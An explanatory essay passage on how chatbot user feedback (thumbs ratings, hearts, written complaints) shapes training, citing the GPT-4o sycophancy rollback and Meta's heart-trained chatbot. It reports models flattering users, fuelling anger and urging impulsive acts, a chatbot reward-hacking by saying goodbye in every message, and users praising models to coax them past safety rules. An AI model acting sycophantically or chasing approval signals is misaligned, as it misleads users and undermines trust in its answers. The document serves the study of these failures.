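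When ratings are this rare, which answers users choose to rate can matter more than the ratings they give. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are good, and users rate 0.8% of the good answers and 0.2% of the bad ones. If every rating is accurate, 80% of the ratings will be positive. A chatbot whose answers are good 80% of the time would get the same result if users rated good and bad answers equally often.

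Written replies, by contrast, contain criticism more often than praise. Peng and colleagues used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 82% contained no clear feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive, so about 94% of the messages with clear feedback were negative. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand and also found that praise was rare.

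A plausible reason is that users who get a wrong answer have to say so to get a better one, while users who get a good answer can move on. Sophie's players had no such reason to favour criticism, since a penalty didn't repair the mistake. The chatbot studies show that the balance of positive and negative feedback depends heavily on how developers collect it. But they cover different chatbots and users, so they don't show that the same person would be generous with the buttons and critical in writing.

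### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Three days later it began to reverse the update, which had made the model too sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

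The update combined several changes, including changes to memory, fresher training data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

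OpenAI named the thumbs data only as a likely contributor. It called this an early assessment and did not report a test that removed the thumbs signal while keeping the other changes. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI more broadly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

Users' approval also affected the decision to release the update. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

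Ratings of language models can mislead when agreeable answers get more approval than they deserve. Generosity alone wouldn't cause this, because a user who gave every answer a thumbs-up would give the model no information about which answers to prefer. Asking people to compare two answers wouldn't remove the preference for agreeable ones, since someone who enjoys flattery can choose the flattering answer from a pair just as easily as give it a thumbs-up.

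Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Claude ratings. Conversations that could distort people's beliefs or leave Claude to make moral judgments and personal decisions for them received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. But the share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its values and then regretted it. A rating given before the consequences are known may therefore accurately record what the user thinks at the time but still be a poor guide to what helped them.

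A live experiment at Meta gives clearer evidence of what happens when a model is trained to earn approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users would respond to a chatbot's message with a heart, which they did for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight their training gave to the predicted hearts, and tested each on at least a million prompts.

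| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in every message, even when the user gave no sign of leaving. Han and colleagues traced this to the training data, where people often used a heart to end a conversation on a friendly note. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. A heart could mean "thanks for your help", but the reward model linked it to the words of the final message. The two heart-trained versions also scored 4% and 16% lower on helpfulness.

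This resembles a positive loop but had a different cause. The training scored each message separately, so it didn't reward the chatbot for planning a series of goodbyes. The chatbot repeated them because each one scored well. A short-sighted learner can avoid the loops that Knox and Stone found and still repeat something that merely happens to accompany praise.

### Written corrections as guidance

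A written correction can do much of what the yellow square did in Sophie's Kitchen. When a user writes "make it shorter", a language model can follow the instruction in its next answer without further training. The correction also implies that the last answer was too long, so it is both feedback on that answer and guidance for the next.

As with the yellow square, the effect may not last. The model may repeat the mistake in a new conversation unless developers train it on what the user said. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to do this without turning the correction into a rating.

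In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains about the extra words. A thumbs-down would give the whole answer one bad mark, including the "YES" that the user wanted. The new method instead takes each token, meaning a word, part of a word or punctuation mark, and asks how likely the model would have been to write it if it had seen the complaint in advance:

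A = log (probability with the complaint in view / probability without it)

Suppose the complaint lowers the probability of the comma after "YES" from 0.5 to 0.05. The comma's value is log(0.05/0.5), or about -2.3, so training makes the comma less likely. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.60 to 0.66, the value of "YES" is about 0.1, and training makes it slightly more likely. When the user's next message is about something else, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns little from it.

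Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on about 14,000 real conversations, chosen because they contained signs of feedback. The gains were mostly modest. One model's score rose from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions and from 62.5% to 63.3% on a test of knowledge. A smaller model improved at following instructions but got slightly worse at hard maths and coding questions. The method also can't distinguish a helpful correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

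Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, come closer to the guidance study's comparison because they tested ratings and guidance separately and together. A second model reads each reply from the user and gives the assistant's previous answer a score of -1, 0 or 1. If the reply contains a useful correction, the model also writes a short hint. They used the scores, the hints or both to teach the assistant the preferences of three users, including a teacher who wanted friendly comments.

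The assistant needed an average of 10.3 sessions to learn a user's preferences when it had both scores and guiding hints, compared with 14.1 with scores alone and 29.7 with hints alone. Adding hints to the scores cut the number of sessions by 27%. Wang and colleagues link the slow learning from hints alone to how few replies contain a usable hint.

However, language models played the users in this experiment. The results show that a learner can benefit from both judgment and guidance, but not how people would divide their messages between the two. The simulated users also sent only ordinary text, and the software had to separate judgment from guidance. Sophie's players made that choice themselves when they clicked on an object or sent a reward.

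Evidence from real users is mixed. Liu and colleagues took answers that users had complained about and had a stronger model rewrite them, either from scratch or using the complaint. They trained two smaller models on the rewritten answers. Using the complaints improved the smaller models' results in three of four comparisons on a test with short questions, but worsened them in all four on a test with longer, more detailed questions. One explanation they offer is that a model trained to guess what users left unsaid may follow detailed instructions less closely.

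Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the grading is at fault. They had two models revise answers from real conversations, once with the user's complaint and once without it. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, and the smaller one in 53% and 26%. Yet an AI judge that compared the two revisions directly tended to prefer the one written without the complaint.

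The figures for real conversations are uncertain, because another AI judge decided whether each problem had been fixed, and its decisions agreed only weakly with those of human checkers. Agreement was much better for errors the researchers had planted. In those cases, the complaint raised the larger model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6%. When only the revision written with the complaint fixed the error, the AI judge chose it just 54.6% of the time.

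This makes it more believable that corrections contain useful guidance and that automatic grading can miss it. It doesn't overturn Liu and colleagues' results, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revised answers, not models trained on them.

### Praise aimed at the next answer

Liu and colleagues read conversations from a site where people test language models and found that some users praised the model to encourage it to break its safety rules and carry out harmful tasks. This is the nearest parallel to anticipatory reward, because the praise is partly a request for what the user wants next. A learner that treats this praise as ordinary feedback will become more likely to repeat the answer that came before it.

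Liu and colleagues don't say how many users did this, so we can't tell from their example how common forward-looking praise is. Their method also treats feedback as a response to the most recent answer, though they acknowledge that users sometimes mean an earlier one.

Even a few misread messages can have a large effect. Peng and colleagues found 572 cases, about 0.3% of their training data, in which a user complained because the model had rightly refused a request. When they left the complaints uncorrected, the reward model's accuracy at recognising good refusals fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. The reward model became better at recognising when the language model should answer a harmless request, which suggests it had learned to mark down refusals in general.

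Researchers could test this directly by giving some chatbot users separate buttons for "this answer was good", "thank you" and "do more of this", and giving others only the usual thumbs-up and thumbs-down. If the first group used "this answer was good" much less often than the second group used thumbs-up, some ordinary thumbs-up ratings were probably thanks or requests. Interviewing users soon after each rating would help to show which.
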